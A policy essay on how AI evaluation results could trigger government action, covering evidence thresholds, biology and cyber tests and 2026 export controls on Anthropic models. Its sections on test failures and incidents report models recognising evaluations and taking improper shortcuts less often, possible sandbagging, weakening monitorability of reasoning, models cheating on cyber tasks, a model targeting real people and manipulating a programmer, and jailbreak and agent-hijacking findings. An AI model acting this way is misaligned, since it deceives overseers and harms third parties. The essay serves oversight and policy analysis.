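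The dilemma is about when to act. It gives a government much less reason to delay deciding what evidence would be enough, since it can decide this years before it has to act. The 2025 edition comes close to this point when it mentions early-warning systems that might reduce the dilemma. Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

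### Evidence that a law can demand

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies to address it. Casper and colleagues call the paper's four recommended milestones "unworkably vague". The fourth milestone was a blueprint matching policy responses to different conditions in society. It could have answered most of the six questions, but the paper did not specify who should write it or by when.

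Bommasani then became one of the lead writers of the report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, the California bill mentioned in the 2024 letter. The report partly accommodates its critics by counting simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, along with harms that people have observed. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do enormous damage.

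The report even uses some of the same history. Energy companies modelled global warming quite accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s while telling the public that the science was uncertain, and the report concludes that independent experts should have been checking their claims. Another case, the early internet, shows how governments that wait too long can lose the chance to deal with a problem while it is still easy to fix. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and by then much of the insecure design was too well established to replace.

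Both sides want transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They differ mainly over how cautious to be about stricter rules, and the California report makes a good case that early rules can miss the risk. Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers questions, which these thresholds don't count. A small company can also build a powerful model, as China's DeepSeek did, so a rule based on a developer's size could miss it. The report advises legislators to allow for replacing the measure as well as adjusting the threshold.

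This is a reason to write rules that officials can revise, and to be careful with the third question. It does not justify leaving all six unanswered, because people can correct a specific threshold if it turns out to be wrong.

Newsom's veto is the best example of a demand for evidence that led to legislation. In his veto message, quoted in the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, he refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened the experts, they reported nine months later, and he signed SB 53 about a year after the veto. He had given a specific group a defined task, and legislators were ready to use the result.

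The law that followed was weaker than the one he rejected. A bill analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Evidence for stricter rules has since come from other sources. In November 2026 Ziosi and her co-authors wrote that risks which had been hypothetical a year earlier were now documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software flaws. They wrote that policymakers still faced the evidence dilemma, and they thought California should not stop at SB 53. But the law does not specify what evidence would justify a stricter one, so legislators will have to debate that from the beginning.

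### When vague wording is reasonable

Promises to act are sometimes vague because nobody can sensibly specify the details yet. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, suggested only that countries might classify risks "where appropriate". Six months later in Seoul, many of the same governments named two kinds of dangerous capability and set a date for proposing thresholds. They probably could not have agreed on numbers in 2023, when government testing of AI had barely begun, but the vague wording kept the negotiation going long enough for them to try.

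An inflexible duty to share everything would be a mistake, because officials may also need discretion for reasons they cannot list in advance. For example, the NSA might have learned of a software flaw from an intelligence source, or the developer might be a foreign company the agency doesn't trust. Either could justify withholding part of an assessment.

A vague promise to act is easiest to defend when someone is already gathering the missing evidence, a date has been set for reviewing it, and the government will still be able to act on that date. The British statement of 2024 met the first condition, because AISI was already testing models. It failed the other two, because it set no date and ministers would have needed an Act of Parliament to stop a release.

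A promise to act when the evidence warrants it starts to look like avoidance if the wording stays the same after the evidence arrives. AISI was three months old when the British government wrote its response. The institute has since broken the safeguards of the best-defended models and watched two models complete a simulated attack. The understanding of risk may still be immature, but no minister has explained what further result would show that it had matured. Asking officials which result from the past two years would have changed the policy, had it been worse, would help show whether they are waiting for evidence.

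It is also a bad sign when a government controls the supply of the evidence it says it needs. If it gives its testers a small budget or lets them stop publishing, it can keep truthfully saying that the evidence is limited.

### One clause rewritten

The executive order's clause is the easiest of the five to repair, because half of it is already specific. A version that passes could read:

> Within 14 days of a developer's request, the Director of the NSA shall determine whether a model exceeds the threshold and inform the developer. If it does, the National Cyber Director shall, within a further 10 days, either recommend specific fixes to the developer or record in writing why none is needed, and shall send a copy to the congressional intelligence committees.

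The new text keeps the original's finding, judge and threshold. It adds a person who must act, a choice between two actions, and two deadlines, so officials could no longer ignore the finding. The first deadline runs from the developer's request, so the Director can't avoid the duty by never deciding. The developer could still ignore the recommended fixes. The clause doesn't stop any release, so it is compatible with the order's ban on creating a licensing requirement.

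The most obvious drawback of the new wording is that it makes the threshold harder to keep secret. If a developer learned that one of its models fell below the threshold and a slightly better one exceeded it, it could work out roughly where the threshold lay and might train its next model to score just below it. Under the original wording, officials can avoid this by telling developers less.

Deadlines would also change how officials work. Fourteen days may be too short to test an unfamiliar model properly, and a hurried official may choose whichever answer is easier to defend. If the threshold were too low and 40 models a year exceeded it, the National Cyber Director's office would have to write 40 decisions and might start copying them from a template. Reviewing the threshold every year would reduce this problem but take up the time of the same few experts.

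The NSA would want an exception letting it stay silent where an answer might expose an intelligence source, and that exception could grow to cover most findings. The drafters could limit it by requiring the Director to tell the intelligence committees each time the NSA used it. Some developers would dislike having a list of unfixed flaws in congressional files, and because the scheme is voluntary, they could choose not to ask for a determination.

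## Whether test results are reliable enough to trigger action

Deadlines and named officials make a promise to act easier to enforce, but enforcing it can do harm if the test that triggers it is often wrong. How accurate the test has to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How sure an official has to be

Let C be the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be safe, and L the loss from releasing one that turns out to be dangerous. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and releasing it has an expected cost of p × L. Restricting is better when

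p > C / (C + L)

Officials can err by leaving a dangerous model unrestricted or by restricting a safe one. If the two errors would do equal harm, officials should restrict a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the first error would do nine times as much harm as the second, a 10% chance that the model is dangerous is enough. The dispute over the burden of proof is therefore partly about how much harm each error would do.

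A test result does not give p directly. Suppose officials test 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are dangerous. Their test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |

A flagged model has a 40/135 chance, or about 30%, of being dangerous, so most flagged models are safe. Restricting flagged models is still justified if L is nine times C, but not if L equals C.

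If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, 20 of the 115 flagged models are dangerous, or 17%. Officials should still restrict the flagged models when L is nine times C. But 30 dangerous models now pass instead of 10, which raises the chance that a cleared model is dangerous from 1.2% to 3.4%. If L were 50 times C, the rule would require officials to restrict any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. They could then release a model that passed the better test but should hold back one that passed the weaker test.

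The better test should change officials' decision only if L is between about 2.4 and 86 times C. Below that range, they should release even the models it flags, and above it, they should restrict even the models it clears. For the weaker test, the range is only about 5 to 29 times C.

These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones. No evaluation body appears to have published how often its tests miss dangerous models or flag safe ones. To measure those error rates, it would need to run the tests on models already known to be dangerous or safe. The 5% share of dangerous models is also uncertain, and it will probably rise as models improve. If the share were 20%, a flag from the better test would mean a 67% chance that the model is dangerous.

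### Biology

The best public evidence on novices comes from a laboratory trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

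The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, or making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest gap in favour of AI was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

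This is some reassurance about mid-2025 models, but less than it first appears. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, slightly worse than the weaker test in the worked example. A regulator who treated "no significant difference" as a pass would pass almost two out of three models that doubled those odds.

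Official findings sound more alarming. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to the UK government's summary, these systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that agents with search and coding tools can also help with, or automate, parts of biological design.

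The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A knowledge test measures what a model can tell an expert examiner, while the trial measured what beginners could do with a model's advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

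The choice of test could therefore determine which models a rule covers. A trigger based on PhD-level knowledge would cover most leading models, while one that required a significant result in a trial like this might cover almost none.

Another problem is that a law could not attach an automatic consequence to tests like Anthropic's November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 until somebody chose the result that would trigger it. In two 16-hour exercises, 27 of the 32 participants reported that they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But none of the resulting reports has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but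 asked what higher number would have crossed it.

### Cyber attacks

Testers can repeat cyber tests cheaply, so chance affects the results much less. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI describes its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Its builders had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had no login credentials and had to take control of the company's research systems.

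GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

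There is little doubt that the model can do this task, but it is harder to say what the result means for real companies. A setup error let the models start with more access to the internal systems than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The testers had also disabled the models' own cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

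The test may understate the danger. Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools, more computing power or a human guide might improve a model's performance.

The American center, CAISI, has tested a real product, which avoids the problem of judging a simulation. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI to attack ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent had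 access to in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

This was a finding of weak safeguards, which is often a firmer basis for automatic action than a finding of capability. Once testers have made an attack work on the real product, nobody can seriously call the flaw a false alarm, so a rule could require the company to fix it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, as CAISI's first impression shows.

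Even so, a rule that blocked any model with a known jailbreak would block every model. The UK government reported in December 2025 that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. A threshold would therefore have to specify how much effort safeguards must withstand, such as the 200 hours in the earlier if-then commitment.

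### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

There is much less public evidence on the other weapons. On chemistry, it includes Scale's DualChem scores and AISI's finding that models' knowledge exceeds that of PhD-level experts. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that CAISI had been testing its models' "chemical-biological" capabilities for more than a year, but gave no scores. None of this measures whether a novice could make a chemical weapon.

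No evaluation body appears to have published a result on radiological or nuclear weapons. America's National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. The agency and Anthropic have mainly published information about a filter they developed to recognise dangerous nuclear questions, and little about how much an unfiltered model would help.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence is classified and how much does not exist. There are good reasons for secrecy. A set of nuclear questions with the correct answers would itself help someone build a weapon, and even publishing a high score would reveal which model could help. But a secret result is a poor basis for an automatic penalty, because the developer cannot check whether its model was wrongly flagged. A law that used such results would need independent reviewers with security clearances.

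### Why tests go wrong

Testers may fail to get a model's best performance out of it, a problem called weak elicitation. In the novice trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed the models a photograph of their work, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. Both limits could have hidden some of the models' usefulness. However, the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

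Models increasingly recognise tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The test was an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave, so the figure does not show that the model recognises tests of weapons knowledge as often or that it does worse on them.

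Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when told the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), also on LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often recognising a test influences the model's choices but hardly estimating the direction or size of the effect.

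The main fear about capability tests is "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly. Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models could do this on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on their own initiative or because a person told them to, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. No evaluation body appears to have reported a model deliberately failing a weapons test. But sandbagging may be getting harder to detect. One way to catch a model misbehaving is to read the reasoning it writes as it works, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the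 researchers had expected.

AISI's investigation of its July 2026 security incident is a good reason to reject a developer's excuse that its model behaved badly only because it recognised the test and knew that nothing was real. In the incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned wrongly that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

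Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI gave each of five models 475 runs at cyber tasks, and all five sometimes cheated, for example by searching the internet for the solution. They cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If testers counted those runs as successes, they might flag a model that could not do the tasks without cheating. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* reports that AISI believes no undetected cheating affects its reported results. But AISI's automated monitor may have missed cases, and when asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

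Tests can overstate or understate the risk because their tasks differ from a real attack. Participants in the novice trial did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, all of which would be obstacles for a terrorist. But a terrorist might have more time than the trial's eight weeks and could work with other people.

Finally, models can become too capable for a test to measure. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, the result shows only that its limit is above the range tested. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for one model was 5 to 66 hours. By November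 2026 METR had harder tasks, but it reported that the task length models could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months and that their capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Harder tests are slow and expensive to produce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one for a human baseline would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. AISI spent five months building and securing its Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. By February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling in less than five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

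A test is useless as a trigger once every new model exceeds its threshold, because it flags all the safe models along with the dangerous ones. In the worked example, a flagged model would then have a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same chance officials gave it before testing.

### Rules that allow for error

A test with these faults can still trigger automatic action if the action is mild enough for the evidence to justify it. Warning defenders takes very little effort, so even a small probability of danger justifies it. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treated the Zero Energy result as reason enough to urge organisations to strengthen their defences without waiting for proof that the models could defeat a live security team.

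Stronger measures require more certainty that a model is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost $900 million, while delaying a safe one for 60 days would cost $100 million and banning it for a year would cost $900 million. If either measure would prevent the entire loss from a dangerous release, the rule justifies a delay when the chance of danger is above 10% and a ban when it is above 50%. The flagged model in the worked example has a 30% chance of being dangerous, so it should be delayed but not banned.

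Officials could use the delay to run a second test. If it is as accurate as the better test and its errors are independent, the probabilities change as follows.

| Results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | What the rule supports |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged once | 30% | A 60-day delay |
| Flagged twice | 77% | A one-year ban |
| Flagged, then cleared | 9% | Release |

A legislature could write these steps into law in advance. But the second test adds much less if it repeats the first test's mistakes, which could happen if both used the same questions or the model recognised both as tests. The second test should therefore use a different method and preferably different testers. This is practical for cyber risks, because a run on a cyber range takes hours or days. It is harder for biology, where the laboratory work in the novice trial took eight weeks and the paper appeared six months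 after that work ended. Officials would also need time to recruit novices, so even a rushed version would be hard to fit into 60 days. They would probably have to use a quicker substitute, such as asking experts to judge the laboratory plans that novices write with the model's help, or accept a longer delay.

If the delay ends automatically unless the second test confirms the danger, a false alarm can't keep a safe model off the market for long. A time limit also stops an outdated threshold from blocking models indefinitely. If the testers were slow, the time-limited extension that Khan suggested for OpenAI's blueprint would give them more time.

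The type of release also matters. A company that only sells access to its model can tighten the filters or withdraw the model when trouble appears, which lowers L. If L is only twice C, officials need a 33% chance of danger to justify holding the model back, so a model flagged once could go on sale under close monitoring. If the company wants to publish the weights and L is therefore nine times C, the threshold falls to 10%, and officials should hold the same model back. The lighter standard for hosted models suits cyber attacks better than biology, because withdrawing a model does nothing about a pathogen that somebody has already made with it.

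Published weights also need a larger margin for error. People can keep improving a downloaded model for years with tools the testers never had, so a score that was accurate at release may later be too low. If L is more than 86 times C, as it might be for a model that could help start a pandemic, even a pass on the better test in the worked example would not justify publishing the weights.

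## What governments have done after learning of dangerous capabilities

A legal duty to respond would add little if officials already responded well when they learned of dangers. Only a few cases are public. In the biggest case, American officials forced two of the world's most capable models offline about a day after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a flaw in one of them. Government testers had examined that model before its launch, but their results did not prompt the order.

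### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, had filters that blocked risky cyber security work, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not prevent every narrower one. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic also maintains the government explicitly approved the release.

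Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of the filters, and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up on a call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Officials had the NSA review Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

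The administration and Anthropic disagree about what Amazon found. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller finding, in which the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit-writing task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

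In the earlier risk formula, the bypass raised s, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. If Anthropic is right, it hardly changed u, the extra help each of them gets, because they could get the same help from a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security specialists supported Anthropic in an open letter, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former NSA official responsible for AI. Officials do not appear to have published the evidence for their version.

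On 12 June several senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, held three calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They urged him to withdraw the models, and he asked for more time and information. A White House official told Politico that they had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Someone close to Anthropic said there was no begging, and that the company was given a 90-minute deadline without any details of the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

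Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. His department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public notice by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for the company, because American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so within five hours it suspended both models for everyone.

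### The reasons and the law behind the order

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* says Lutnick's letter cited a fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says he gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. Both outlets had seen the letter, and both accounts can be right if he named the kind of risk that the law requires but gave no facts to support it.

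Citing an unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that another reason for the order was officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for export controls before Fable's launch. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude, which one of them called reckless. The bypass may therefore have been only the last of several grievances, so it is hard to know what Anthropic would have had to do to avoid the order.

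Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It repeated its support for a statutory power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process, which it said this order had lacked.

Lawyers questioned whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order. When someone uses a model, it stays on the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in specific countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country. Officials could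 reply that access leaks some of the technology, because people can train a rival model on a large number of answers.

Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyber attack might qualify. But the order restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Decisions under this law are mostly exempt from the usual judicial review, so the order's weak legal basis did not make it easy to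 challenge.

Other critics were more concerned about fairness. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. It suggested that they could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what steps would eliminate it and whether other models shared it. Dean Ball, who had proposed voluntary testing in May, called the removal arbitrary and abrupt, as quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, defended the order on 13 June. About two weeks later, after officials had also asked OpenAI to limit a release, he warned that departing from a pro-innovation strategy was dangerous, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

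### How the models came back

Official testers played a larger part in ending the restrictions than in starting them. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more. Its new filter blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and those requests go to an older model instead.

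Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is true, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its senior officials had treated as a national security problem. But Anthropic benefits from this account, and CAISI has not published its tests.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, though he could still change the list at any time. He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after suspending it.

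By then Anthropic had also committed to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company did not keep its commitments. An order about one bypass had thus led to a continuing arrangement for future models, without a statute or a public rule. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, so other developers could not tell what would satisfy them.

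### The request about GPT-5.6

While the Anthropic models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had shown the model to federal agencies, and officials learned that its capabilities were "Mythos-like", according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Although nobody had reported a jailbreak, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

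OpenAI agreed, although the officials invoked no legal power. Quartz (2026) reported that the first release, on 26 June, went to 20 partners, and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July.

Officials would not say that they had cleared GPT-5.6 for release. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source described a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. The official cited the June executive order's ban on compulsory licensing. But two weeks earlier, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI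 had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, though its discussions with officials about the release had begun before then.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI complained that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI still fared better than Anthropic, since it had some customers throughout, knew about the restriction before its launch and received no threat of prosecution. Officials might justify the difference by saying OpenAI cooperated, and a source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic might need only an "attitude fix". A company's attitude may be a fair reason for choosing a request over an order, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

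### Flaws that official testers reported

Developers have responded quickly in the known cases where CAISI and AISI reported safeguard flaws. In July 2025, CAISI showed that an attacker could take over a ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. AISI's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards also led to changes. Anthropic gave government testers early versions of its safeguards and used their findings to improve its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

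The testers had no power to order these fixes, but the fixes were cheap and improved the products. These cases don't show whether a company would act as quickly if it had to give up a launch to address a finding. The companies were also the main source for reports of the fixes, and a developer is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed than one it left open.

Neither the British nor the American government is known to have restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 in response to AISI's security incident of July 2026. The institute's investigators examined 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). A version of Mythos 5 without safety filters had tried to manipulate a real programmer.

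Officials shut down Mythos 5 over Amazon's report about the safeguards on its sister model, but apparently left it available after a government laboratory saw it target a real person. There are some good reasons for the difference. AISI had switched off the filters and its test environment had failed to contain the model, so ordinary customers did not face the same danger. Mythos 5 was also available only to vetted organisations. But the government has not publicly explained the difference.

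### Evaluations of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly warned against relying on foreign AI.

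No American or British official could have ordered DeepSeek to fix this. Several federal agencies and states had banned its app from official devices months before the evaluation, mostly because of where it sent users' data. In December 2025 Congress passed a law that named DeepSeek and told the Defense Department to keep the company's AI off its systems. The evaluation may have helped win support for the law, but the exclusion did not depend on test results and would have applied even to a DeepSeek model with excellent safeguards.

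Neither the American nor the British government is known to have restricted Kimi K3 because of CAISI and AISI's joint assessment. An American licence requirement would not have stopped its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, from publishing the weights. Officials could protect departments that use the model by banning it from government computers, but a ban would not protect the people whom an attacker might target with it.

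Of the developers in these cases, DeepSeek therefore had the weakest safeguards and faced the mildest response. This was partly justified, because its models were less capable than the best American ones, so attackers gained less from getting past the safeguards. That justification weakens as the gap in capability closes. Anthropic found in its own tests that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report on Fable 5, and Kimi K2.7 stayed available while Fable 5 was offline.

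### AISI's letter to the prime minister

In late November 2026 AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn about the direction of the whole AI field. It said that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this was accelerating, and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though that remained highly uncertain. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that Burnham received the letter over a weekend and read parts of it to a committee of MPs on Monday 30 November.

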